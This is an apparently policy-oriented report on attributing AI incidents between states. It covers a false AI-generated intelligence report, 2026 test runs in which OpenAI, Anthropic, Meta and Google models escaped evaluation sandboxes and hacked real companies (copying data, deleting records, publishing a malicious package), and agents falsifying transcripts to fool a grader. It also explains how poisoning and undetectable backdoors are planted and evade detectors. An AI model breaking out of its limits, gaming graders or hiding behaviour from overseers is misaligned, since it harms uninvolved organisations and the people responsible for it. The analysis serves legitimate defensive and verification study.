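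Beijing might also have concluded that Washington wanted to board the ship anyway and used the intelligence as a pretext. 环球时报 reports that some social media users suspected the military of blaming AI for its own weaknesses, and cites two intelligence failures from before AI: the false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion and the American strike on a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. A distrustful Chinese official could instead read both cases as evidence that Washington finds whatever intelligence it needs. The United States also had a motive, since it was at war with Iran and was reportedly seizing cargo ships.

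Nuclear components would be a strange pretext, however, because a search can disprove the claim within hours. A planner would do better with an accusation that is harder to refute, unless the aim was to frighten shipping companies or to look for something else on board. The Americans' decision to cancel the operation is better evidence against a pretext, since a government looking for an excuse would be unlikely to stop because the intelligence was false. Washington would not have had this evidence if the boarding had gone ahead.

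### What Washington could have shown Beijing

According to CNN's sources, the signals intelligence was classified. Most of the other evidence was probably secret too, since reports based on intercepts are normally classified.

| Evidence | What it could help to show | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the analyst's questions and the chatbot's answers | Whether the model or the analyst introduced the error | Probably classified, and easy to forge |
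| Intercepted communications | That the raw intelligence did not mention nuclear components | Classified, and would reveal what the United States can intercept |
| Public sources the chatbot used | Whether somebody planted false information | Not secret, but Washington could leave some out |
| Orders and planning messages | When and why commanders decided to board | Probably classified, and would reveal tactics |
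| A repeat of the same question to the same model | That the model makes this mistake without help | May give a different answer, and needs the classified data |
| The ship's cargo | That the report was false | Not secret, but says little about intent |

The cargo would be the easiest evidence to share but the least useful, because finding no nuclear components should hardly change Beijing's estimate of American intent. A search would almost certainly find none whether the false report came from a model error, an analyst's error or planted data, or was a pretext.

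The intercepts would help much more. If nuclear components were mentioned in the chatbot's answer but not in the intercepts, a pretext would look less likely. But sharing the intercepts would also show Beijing which communications the Americans can read, and China would presumably protect those better. Washington could black out the sensitive passages, though Beijing would have to trust that the hidden text did not change the meaning.

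Beijing would also need to know that the record of the conversation was genuine, because a guilty government could quickly fake one. Automatic, tamper-proof logs with reliable timestamps could show that the conversation took place before the order to board, but not that the analyst had asked the question in good faith.

The United States has tried to explain a mistake like this to China before. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The bombers hit the building on their target list, but American intelligence had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The next month an American envoy went to Beijing and explained how analysts had misjudged the agency's location and why their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. China called the explanation unconvincing. The United States later paid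 compensation and relations recovered, but the two governments never agreed on what had happened.

### Chinese reactions and the incident channel

Chinese state media reacted mildly to CNN's story, which was easy to do because no one had boarded the ship. The Global Times article *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes experts who treat the episode as an AI error. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, called for mechanisms to stop technical failures from turning into security crises, and said that these need not involve sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data. Leaving out such information would make the mechanisms easier to agree on, but it would exclude most of the evidence Washington would need to prove an honest mistake.

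Some commentary links the episode to the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on about a week after CNN's report. The summary at the top of 虎嗅网's article calls the false report the "direct cause". The article bases this mainly on the order of events, and acknowledges that neither government had linked the two in its statements by 28 September. The talks took place two days after CNN published, which left little time to devise a new channel in response, though American officials may have had the episode in mind since the spring.

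## AI models that broke into real computer systems during tests, 2026

In 2026 several AI models broke into the systems of real companies, although nobody had meant them to, while AI developers and, in one case, a government institute were testing how well the models could hack. None of these tests was a military operation, but a company that finds an unknown AI in its network has to work out whose it is and whether the owner meant to send it, much as State B does.

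### Five days without a suspect

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events. They looked like the work of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. Hugging Face could tell which passwords and data the agents had reached, but not which model powered them. It named no suspect and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

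Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing them on hacking exercises and had switched off the usual safeguards against misuse to measure the models' full ability. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find material that would help them pass the exercises.

At first, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew that OpenAI's agents were behind the intrusion. On 17 July, four days after it ended, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because it knew the intruder had taken them. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the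 same storage account.

If anyone had accused OpenAI on 17 July, it could have denied responsibility in good faith and been wrong. A government whose AI agents escaped from a test could make the same mistake, and would then have to withdraw its denial during a crisis.

On the day of the announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He had good reason to believe this, because OpenAI had come forward voluntarily and an attacker would be unlikely to break into a company to cheat on a test. However, the two companies' first accounts described materially different routes into Hugging Face's systems, though OpenAI's later technical report contains elements of both. Rival governments could easily have taken such a discrepancy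 for a lie.

Hugging Face repaired the damage before it had a full explanation. The agents had left pieces of exercise code all over its systems, and its engineers struggled to tell this code from real malware, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. When they were unsure, they rebuilt the system, and in all they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

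OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic added a fourth on 9 September.

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but did not say which systems were off limits. The test machines were in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises.

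- In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it found no way to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. In four separate runs it attacked the real one, and it copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Its written reasoning acknowledged that the company was real, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise.
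- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run, the model usually went on attacking, so stopping may have been luck.

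The victims had not complained, and the two organizations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic missed the January incident for about seven months, partly because its first search overlooked a set of transcripts. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

### How Anthropic changed its mind

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It said Claude had attacked real systems because it believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were simulated. Six weeks later the company withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them.

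Most of the evidence came from experiments on Mythos 5. During the incident, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of them as signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly described 1% of them that way. Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model wrote more often that it might be real, but went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from publishing the package there.

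Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away inconvenient evidence, and had pursued their task recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions and no goal beyond the exercise. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

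The incidents were accidents caused by a wrong network setting under the July interpretation, but under the September one, the Mythos 5 case looks more like an unauthorized act. It is hard to say which instruction the model exceeded, since nobody had told it where it could not go. Under both interpretations, Anthropic did not intend the harm. A victim state would care most about Anthropic's intent, which no experiment on the model's beliefs can establish.

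### Several companies, one contractor

Meta confirmed in early August that its Muse Spark model had also broken into another company during a test. Irregular, which had run this test too, said it was "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Google followed in September, and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that its model had entered three companies' systems.

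Models from four large American developers broke into other organizations within a year, which a foreign government might have seen as a campaign. The count is misleading because one contractor's error explains both the Anthropic and Meta cases, so they are not independent. Sikorski's count of drones over Poland is misleading for the same reason.

The British case is closer to a dispute between states because a government body ran the test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet, to which the institute had deliberately connected it. If the model had damaged a foreign ministry's network, Britain could not have blamed a private company and would have had to explain why a model with its safeguards removed was online.

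### An espionage campaign run through Claude

A year earlier, people had used Claude to break into computer systems on purpose. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025. The operators targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and made a few other decisions, such as approving the move from scouting a network to attacking it.

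Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. China denied involvement, as almost any accused government would. As the model's provider, Anthropic could see the operators' accounts and requests, and the choice of targets is consistent with a state intelligence service. But it published no code, network records or other technical data that would let outsiders check the attribution. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it has campaigned for tighter American controls on chip exports to China.

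The attribution to Chinese spies is plausible, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust. The operators used Claude, an American model whose owner can read everything they ask of it, when Chinese models were available. That could mean someone wanted China to be blamed. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the work, and that the operators accepted losing their accounts in exchange for a few successful break-ins.

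### What the victim sees and what the developer sees

| Case | What a victim could see | What the developer's records showed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, 2026 | Thousands of rapid automated actions, stolen credentials, leftover exercise code | Agents working on hacking exercises that nobody had meant to involve Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's test incidents, 2026 | Possibly nothing; otherwise break-ins, copied data and deleted records | A fictional target, a statement that there was no internet access, and a wrong network setting |
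| Espionage through Claude, 2025 | Rapid automated break-ins and stolen data | Real organizations as targets, and people who approved the next steps |

A victim would struggle to tell the test break-ins from the espionage campaign. Stolen data would not prove espionage, because Opus 4.7 also copied user data in bulk during the tests. The developer's records separate the cases much better, but the instructions alone do not, because Claude was told in both cases that its attack was harmless. In the tests, Anthropic told it to attack a target and assured it that everything was simulated, while the espionage operators told it that it was doing defensive security testing.

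The clearer difference is in what the people did. The spies picked real organizations and came back to approve the next steps. Anthropic's test runs each lasted between 10 and 34 hours without human intervention, and the company learned about the break-ins months later. A government trying to show its innocence would therefore need to disclose both the run and what its staff did before and after it.

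In the espionage case, the developer was also not the suspect. Anthropic held records about a customer and had good reason to give them to the authorities. When a state runs a model on its own computers, as a military presumably would for secret operations, there is no such third party, and the suspect holds all the records.

### Logs as evidence of intent

Suppose an AI agent from State A breaks into the network that controls State B's ports, and A says that a test went wrong. A can offer B the agent's transcript, its instructions and the network settings. B can check part of this against its own records. Hugging Face, for example, recovered about 17,600 of its intruder's actions, largely from logs the agent had left on an outside service. If A's transcript did not match such a record, B would know that something was missing or false.

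But B can check only what the agent did, not what A told it to do. A forger could keep the real list of actions and replace only the page of instructions at the top, then use an AI model to rewrite the reasoning between the actions to match. A digital fingerprint of the transcript, given to a neutral body as soon as the run ends, would expose such changes. As in the Chinese ship case, though, it would not prove good faith, because a planner could have given the fictional target the same name as a real one from the start.

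The records can also be wrong without the operator's knowledge. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by three outside researchers, reports that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. The agents were trying to deceive their exercise's automated grader, not human investigators. But a state could hand over such a transcript in good faith, and a rival that found the false passages would naturally blame the state.

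Selectively chosen transcripts are harder to detect than forged ones. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006. From those six transcripts alone, B could not tell whether the model kept reaching real companies by chance or somebody had repeated the exercise until it hit a useful one. B would also need the harmless runs, but those would reveal how A tests its models, what the models can do and which unpatched software flaws they have found. OpenAI's agents, for example, had discovered flaws unknown to the software's maker, and a full transcript would have shown any reader how to exploit them.

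An innocent party may have other good reasons to hold back evidence. Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others to protect the companies that Claude had attacked, a reason that a guilty state could also give.

Investigators of an AI incident have one advantage over those who examined the BrahMos launch, because they can run the system again and question it. Anthropic stopped copies of Mythos 5 partway through the transcript and asked whether its actions might cause real harm. The answers were unreliable evidence. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of cases normally, and in 27% when it was told that no operator would read the answer. Only someone with access to the model can run such experiments, and State A would be unlikely to give State B access to a military one.

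Outside inspectors could examine the evidence without publishing it. Wijk and colleagues, of the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, whereas OpenAI had said in July that the agents were trying to get the test solutions. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the researchers' findings except the inquiry's general scope and terms, and the inquiry did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies. The researchers said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

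Anthropic agreed to an eight-week investigation by METR, with an option to extend it and permission for employees to share confidential information. In October it gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its own employees have, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. These arrangements work because both sides are under the same legal system and expect to work together again. Neither the United States nor China would give the other's investigators such access to its cyber command. Experts from a neutral country might get some access, but they would probably see less than METR did, and both the suspect and the victim would have to trust them.

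### Whether AI makes attackers harder to identify

The Hugging Face intrusion supports the concern that attackers are harder to tell apart when AI carries out most of the attack. The company had thousands of recorded actions to study but could not identify the model.

Motive also becomes a less reliable guide. Investigators often ask who would profit from an attack, but nobody stood to profit from the one on Hugging Face. Mythos 5 had not targeted the security company it entered, since it had published its package without knowing the company existed. An analyst looking for a sensible motive behind either break-in would probably have accused the wrong party.

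However, the agents in these incidents left an enormous number of traces. Hugging Face found the agent's logs, its exercise code and the name of a server at OpenAI, the American company whose agents these turned out to be. AI helped Hugging Face analyse the traces in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused the job because their safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines.

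These traces are encouraging, but they came from agents that nobody had sent on a secret mission. A state's operators would try to remove such traces or leave false ones. Even at Hugging Face, the server name could have belonged to another victim, and only OpenAI's records settled the matter. The evidence so far suggests that AI agents make it easier to reconstruct what happened and perhaps to find the computers involved. There is much less evidence that they make it easier to prove who gave the order, particularly when the suspect runs its own model.

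Since the 2026 incidents, a government can more believably blame a break-in on an AI model that escaped a test. Before July, that excuse would have sounded absurd, but now the government can point to four companies that had to admit it had happened to them. Engineers learned from Stuxnet to suspect sabotage in ordinary failures, but the escaped tests also make it plausible for a real attacker to claim an accident. Any of the proposed red lines on AI cyber operations would need a rule for a state that crosses one and says its model did so by accident during a test.

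## Poisoned data and hidden backdoors: can an investigation tell a planted fault from a natural one?

Suppose State A's engineers trace the shooting of State B's frigate to the patrol vessel's targeting model, which classified the frigate as an attacking missile boat. The engineers have the model, the data A trained it on and the image it misclassified. B will probably get far less than this, although it could probably get the navigation data or agent logs in the earlier cases. Even with all this evidence, A's engineers may not be able to tell whether somebody planted the fault.

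### What the model, the data and the image can reveal

Most misclassifications happen without sabotage. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* gives the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Broad training data does not fully prevent this. If engineers test a weapon only in temperate Europe and keep adjusting it until it does well there, it may perform badly in the tropics even if its training data included tropical images.

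Someone may instead have altered the image (an adversarial example), added misleading examples to the training data (poisoning), or given the model a backdoor. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data. An attacker with access to the finished model can also create one by changing the model's weights directly, which leaves the training data clean.

| Cause | The image | The training data | The model |
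|---|---|---|---|
| Natural error | Often unusual light, weather or angle | Often few similar scenes | Tends to repeat the mistake on similar images |
| Adversarial example | Small or odd alterations | Nothing wrong | Classifies the unaltered scene correctly |
| Poisoned data, no trigger | Nothing unusual | Mislabelled or slanted examples | May misclassify a whole type of ship |
| Backdoor | Contains the trigger, which may look like ordinary clutter | Examples with the trigger, unless the attacker changed the model directly | Works normally until the trigger appears |

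An innocent fault can look just like a backdoor. Suppose most of A's pictures of hostile missile boats came from one aircraft, whose camera printed the date in a corner. The model may learn to associate the printed date with hostile boats, and it will then misclassify a frigate photographed by the same camera. Nobody planted the fault, but the date acts as a trigger, and the model works well on pictures without it. To rule out sabotage, the engineers would have to find out how those pictures got into the data, and the navy's files would help them more than the model would.

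### A backdoor from 250 documents

Planting a simple backdoor takes surprisingly little poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text.

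With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested produced gibberish after a trigger phrase and wrote normally without it, but with 100 the attack failed. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and successful attacks caused increases of more than 200.

The same 250 poisoned documents worked on both the smallest and the largest models in this experiment, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison.

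However, the backdoor only garbled text, an effect the researchers chose because they could measure it easily during training. It did not make a model lie, leak secrets or choose a target. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant.

In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues produced a more dangerous backdoor by giving a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, extra training (fine-tuning) on partly poisoned data. The model learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse them otherwise. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But an attacker using this method needs access to a developer's own fine-tuning data, perhaps through a contractor, and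 cannot rely on the developer collecting poisoned pages from the web.

These were language models, and a patrol vessel would more likely use an image classifier. Armed forces do use language models to advise commanders, though. According to IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, military decision-support systems rely partly on commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude, which is reportedly part of Palantir's Maven Smart System. Developers may not have tested such models enough for security and reliability, according to the same analysis.

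The small number makes the poisoned documents harder to find and the attacker harder to identify. If a training document averages 1,000 tokens (word fragments), 250 poisoned documents are about one in a million of those in the 260 billion tokens used to train the experiment's largest models. A search for gibberish would find the poisoned documents in this experiment, but not poison that reads like ordinary text. One person with a few websites could write 250 documents, so the size of the attack is not evidence that a state was behind it.

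### Poison that seems harmless on its own

Investigators who find a suspicious batch of data could train a model on it to check for a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that this test can miss a working backdoor.

Researchers told a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on these lists still answered in English. Then they added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

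Extra training time does not explain the result. When the researchers trained a copy on the poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as they used for the largest mixture, it still produced no German. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the backdoor worked best when 30% of them were poisoned and did not work at all when all of them were.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression model. Suppose the tendency to answer in German has two parts: a, which applies when the prompt asks for a list of numbers, and b, which applies when it mentions Michael. Every poisoned example has both features, so the poisoned data determines only the sum:

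a + b = 1

Training tends to tie most of this to the task, so a is large and b is small. If Michael then asks for a short story, only b applies, and the answer is in English. The clean examples are requests for numbers that don't mention Michael, answered by a model with no German instruction. Training on them pushes a towards 0, so b has to rise towards 1, and the name becomes a trigger.

A model can pass on German through lists of numbers only to a model with the same starting point, but the dilution effect is more general. In an experiment closer to a targeting system, Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The classifier then mistook other digits with the patch for a 7 in 9.8% of cases. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images without the patch, the rate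 rose to 60.5%.

A sounder test would be to retrain the model without the suspicious batch and compare the two versions. Retraining a large model is expensive, and results vary by chance from run to run, so one comparison may be inconclusive.

In one of the experiments, a safety measure created a backdoor. Developers sometimes train a model on examples of cheating together with a prompt that openly asks for cheating, hoping that it will cheat only when asked. Clarke and colleagues mixed such examples with ordinary ones. Under the prompt that asked for cheating, the share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 6.7% to 15.7%, while under a normal prompt it did not change. The increase is modest, but it means that an investigator could find a hidden behaviour with a trigger that no saboteur had planted.

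### How well detectors work

Software can also search a finished model for backdoors without knowing the trigger. Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector, calculates how much it must alter images to make the model assign them to each class, and flags the model if one class needs an unusually small alteration. It works well against simple triggers, such as a patch in a corner, but can miss triggers spread across the whole image.

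In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) tested Neural Cleanse and two other detectors against a backdoor they had designed. They used three types of image classifier and three image sets, including one of traffic signs. On a standard set of images of everyday objects, the trigger worked at least 93% of the time, and the classifiers lost 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy on normal images.

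The detectors had an average "distinguishing advantage" of 0.12. This is generally the share of backdoored models that a detector flags minus the share of clean models it flags, so 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An advantage of 0.12 could mean that a detector flags 56% of backdoored models and 44% of clean ones. If A's engineers initially thought a backdoor 10% likely, such an alarm would raise their estimate only to about 12%. It could also mean that a detector flags 12% of backdoored models and no clean ones, so alarms would be rare but conclusive. An investigator needs to know both rates for models like the one aboard the vessel.

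The result is stronger evidence about this attack than about backdoors in general, because Choudhary and colleagues designed the attack to escape detection. The attack also has a weakness that an investigator could exploit. It hides its changes under random noise, and the proof of undetectability compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has received only the noise. A navy that had kept the original could compare it with the model in use, number by number, and see that somebody had changed the model. The navy would not know whether the change was a backdoor, but it would have good reason to ask who made it.

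### The undetectability theorem

For some kinds of model, there is a mathematical reason to think no practical backdoor detector will ever work. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a client that pays an outside company to train a classifier. A dishonest company can deliver a backdoored model and keep a secret key, which lets it change the model's answer by slightly altering almost any input.

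The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test D raises an alarm almost equally often for both models:

|Pr[D(h) = alarm] − Pr[D(h′) = alarm]| ≈ 0

A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. This covers practically any test that someone could run on a large model, so the theorem also applies to detectors that nobody has invented yet.

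The investigator's level of access matters a lot. With black-box access, investigators can submit inputs and read the answers but cannot look inside the model. With white-box access, they can see every number in the model, and in this theorem they also have the training data.

The black-box version uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. The dishonest company adds a signature check to the model. Almost every input fails the check and gets the normal answer. To get the answer it wants, the company alters an input so that it contains a valid signature. To find such an input by testing, an investigator would in effect have to forge a signature.

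This works with any model and requires only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. But the construction does not hide the signature check from someone who can look inside the model, so A's engineers might find it.

The white-box version is harder to defeat but covers fewer models. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, in which some of the numbers are random and stay fixed during training. The dishonest company uses the correct training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a pattern in them. Telling these numbers apart from properly random ones is as hard as solving one of two problems. One is finding short distances between points in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The other, the planted clique problem, is detecting whether somebody has hidden a tightly connected group in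 a random network.

A modern targeting model has many layers, so the white-box theorem does not directly apply to it. The theorem also describes an inspection before anyone has used the backdoor, whereas after a shooting the engineers have an image that may contain the trigger. In the white-box version, the company activates the backdoor by adding the same key to every input, so an investigator who has the original and altered versions of an image can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. A camera at sea rarely records the same scene twice, but an attacker who altered the image digitally may have left the original in the vessel's memory.

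Signatures do not reveal the key in this way. The engineers could still replay the image with a little random noise added, which would break a simple signature. If the model then classified the frigate correctly, a natural error would be less likely but still possible, because a little noise also removes some natural errors. Goldwasser and colleagues also note that an attacker can make the signature tolerate some noise.

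### Planted faults that also occur naturally

In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa proved a related theorem in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extending white-box backdoors to networks with many layers. The theorem requires the first layer to be a fixed set of random numbers that compresses the input, and the other layers to meet certain conditions. Someone who holds the backdoor's key can change an input substantially while the model's output stays almost the same, and could use this to hide a change that should have raised an alarm.

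The clean and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even an investigator with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the statistical difference between the models is roughly proportional to √(m/n). This part of the result doesn't depend on a cryptographic assumption.

Models of this kind without a planted backdoor have the same weakness. They also contain pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output, but nobody can find such a pair in a reasonable time without a key. Even if an investigator found one, it would not prove that anyone had planted it. If somebody had used the weakness, that would be much better evidence, because it would suggest that they had the key.

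Bogdanov and colleagues also report a flaw in the lattice-based backdoor of 2022, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them. Without the key, an attacker can efficiently find stronger ways to fool the model than the key provides, so the backdoor is still undetectable but gives its owner no special power. If a model fails because of an altered image, investigators therefore cannot assume that the attacker had a key.

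### Whether the assumptions survived 2026

The 2022 theorem depends on unproven assumptions, and in autumn 2026 AI systems solved several problems closely related to them. As far as is publicly known, the assumptions have not been disproved.

One-way functions cannot exist if P equals NP, that is, if every problem whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve. Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 28 November, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation about discoveries too dangerous to publish. OpenAI had already refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve. But a method can be faster than exponential and still far too slow to be efficient, so the refutation does not rule out one-way functions.

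Two days later Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks certain structured lattices. These have special algebraic properties that make encryption more efficient, as Ryan explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026). The 2022 theorem relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have this structure. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by CIRG, a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. The lattice assumption therefore looks slightly safer than before.

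The planted clique problem also remains hard. Among a million people, any two of whom have a one-in-two chance of knowing each other, the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else will by chance have a little over 30 members. If somebody secretly introduces 100 people to one another, that group is far too large to be a coincidence, but no known method finds it efficiently.

Known efficient methods can find a hidden group only if its size is at least roughly the square root of the population, here about 1,000, give or take a constant factor. In September, *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) still described finding much smaller groups as widely believed to be hard. In November, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) proposed a new encryption method that relies partly on a version of this conjecture.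 The safety margin is smaller than for lattice problems, however, because searching for a hidden group among n people takes only about n^(log n) steps, far fewer than an exponential number.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A navy may be able to disable a backdoor that it cannot detect. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding different random noise to several copies of each input, running the classifier on each copy, and averaging the outputs. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's alteration, the alteration has almost no effect. But more noise makes the classifier less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger alteration. A pattern painted on a ship's hull would probably be too large to average away.

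Further training on clean data is less reliable. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, this training slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. Choudhary and colleagues found that it worked on some image classifiers but not on others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that standard training does not change it. However, a model that never changes in training would look suspicious.

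Removing a backdoor might let A send its other patrol vessels back to sea, but it would not explain the shooting. An error that disappears after retraining is weak evidence of a backdoor, because retraining can also correct a natural error. A would need to keep an untouched copy of the model, because retraining may erase the evidence.

### Signed records of training

Investigators can learn things from training records that they cannot learn from the finished model. A could keep a list of every data file, its supplier and the date it arrived, along with the training code, the random numbers and saved copies of the model. It could sign digital fingerprints of all these and deposit them with an outside body. After the shooting, the engineers could use the fingerprints to check whether the model aboard the vessel was the one they had trained and tested. If it was, nobody had changed it since,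 and they could concentrate on the data and the training process.

Signed records do not prove that the data was free of poisoning. If a contractor poisoned its photographs before delivering them, A would have signed the poisoned files. But the records would show which contractor supplied them and when, which would give investigators somewhere to start.

A stronger approach is to have the developer prove mathematically that it trained the model as agreed. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such a proof can still miss their white-box backdoor, because the attacker changes only the random numbers used in training. The client could supply those numbers, demand proof that they are random, or have several independent servers generate them together. This approach takes considerably more computing than training alone. It also works only when both sides agree on the training method in advance, not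 when the developer uses its own expertise to design the model.

The signatures must also remain secure for as long as the weapon is in service. On 2 December 2026 American agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the National Security Agency also told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several cryptographic methods, including some widely used to sign software. The agency did not say in its guidance that anyone had broken them.

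If someone broke a signature method, a forger could invent a training history for an old model. Ryan notes that some systems have begun to sign software with ML-DSA, a newer standard based on structured lattices. CIRG recommends combining methods that rely on different mathematics, so that a record stays secure if one of them fails. An outside body could also expose a forgery if it had kept dated copies of the fingerprints that the forger could not alter.

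### What State A could show State B

If A's engineers find the trigger, A can demonstrate the backdoor without handing over the model. B's experts could bring their own pictures of ships and watch the model classify them with and without the trigger. If the model identified nearly all of them correctly without the trigger but classified them as missile boats when it was added, the pattern would be unlikely to be a coincidence. B would also want proof that A had not added the backdoor after the shooting, and a fingerprint of the model taken before the incident could provide that.

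A would have much more trouble proving that a model has no backdoor. B might suspect that A had secretly built its vessels to attack B's ships on a signal. Even if A handed over every number in the model, tests that found no backdoor would not rule one out. Fujimoto and Benz see some promise in interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network do, but say it does not yet produce evidence that AI experts would universally accept. Sharing the model would still be a sign of good faith.

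B could prove tampering without knowing who did it. A third state might have wanted A and B to fight. A contractor's employee might have had a grudge, or a vandal might have posted poisoned documents online without knowing that A's navy would use them. A could also have planted the backdoor itself, so that it could attack B deliberately and use real evidence of tampering as an excuse. The data may have been poisoned years before the shooting, so B could not narrow down the suspects by asking who was near the vessel that night.

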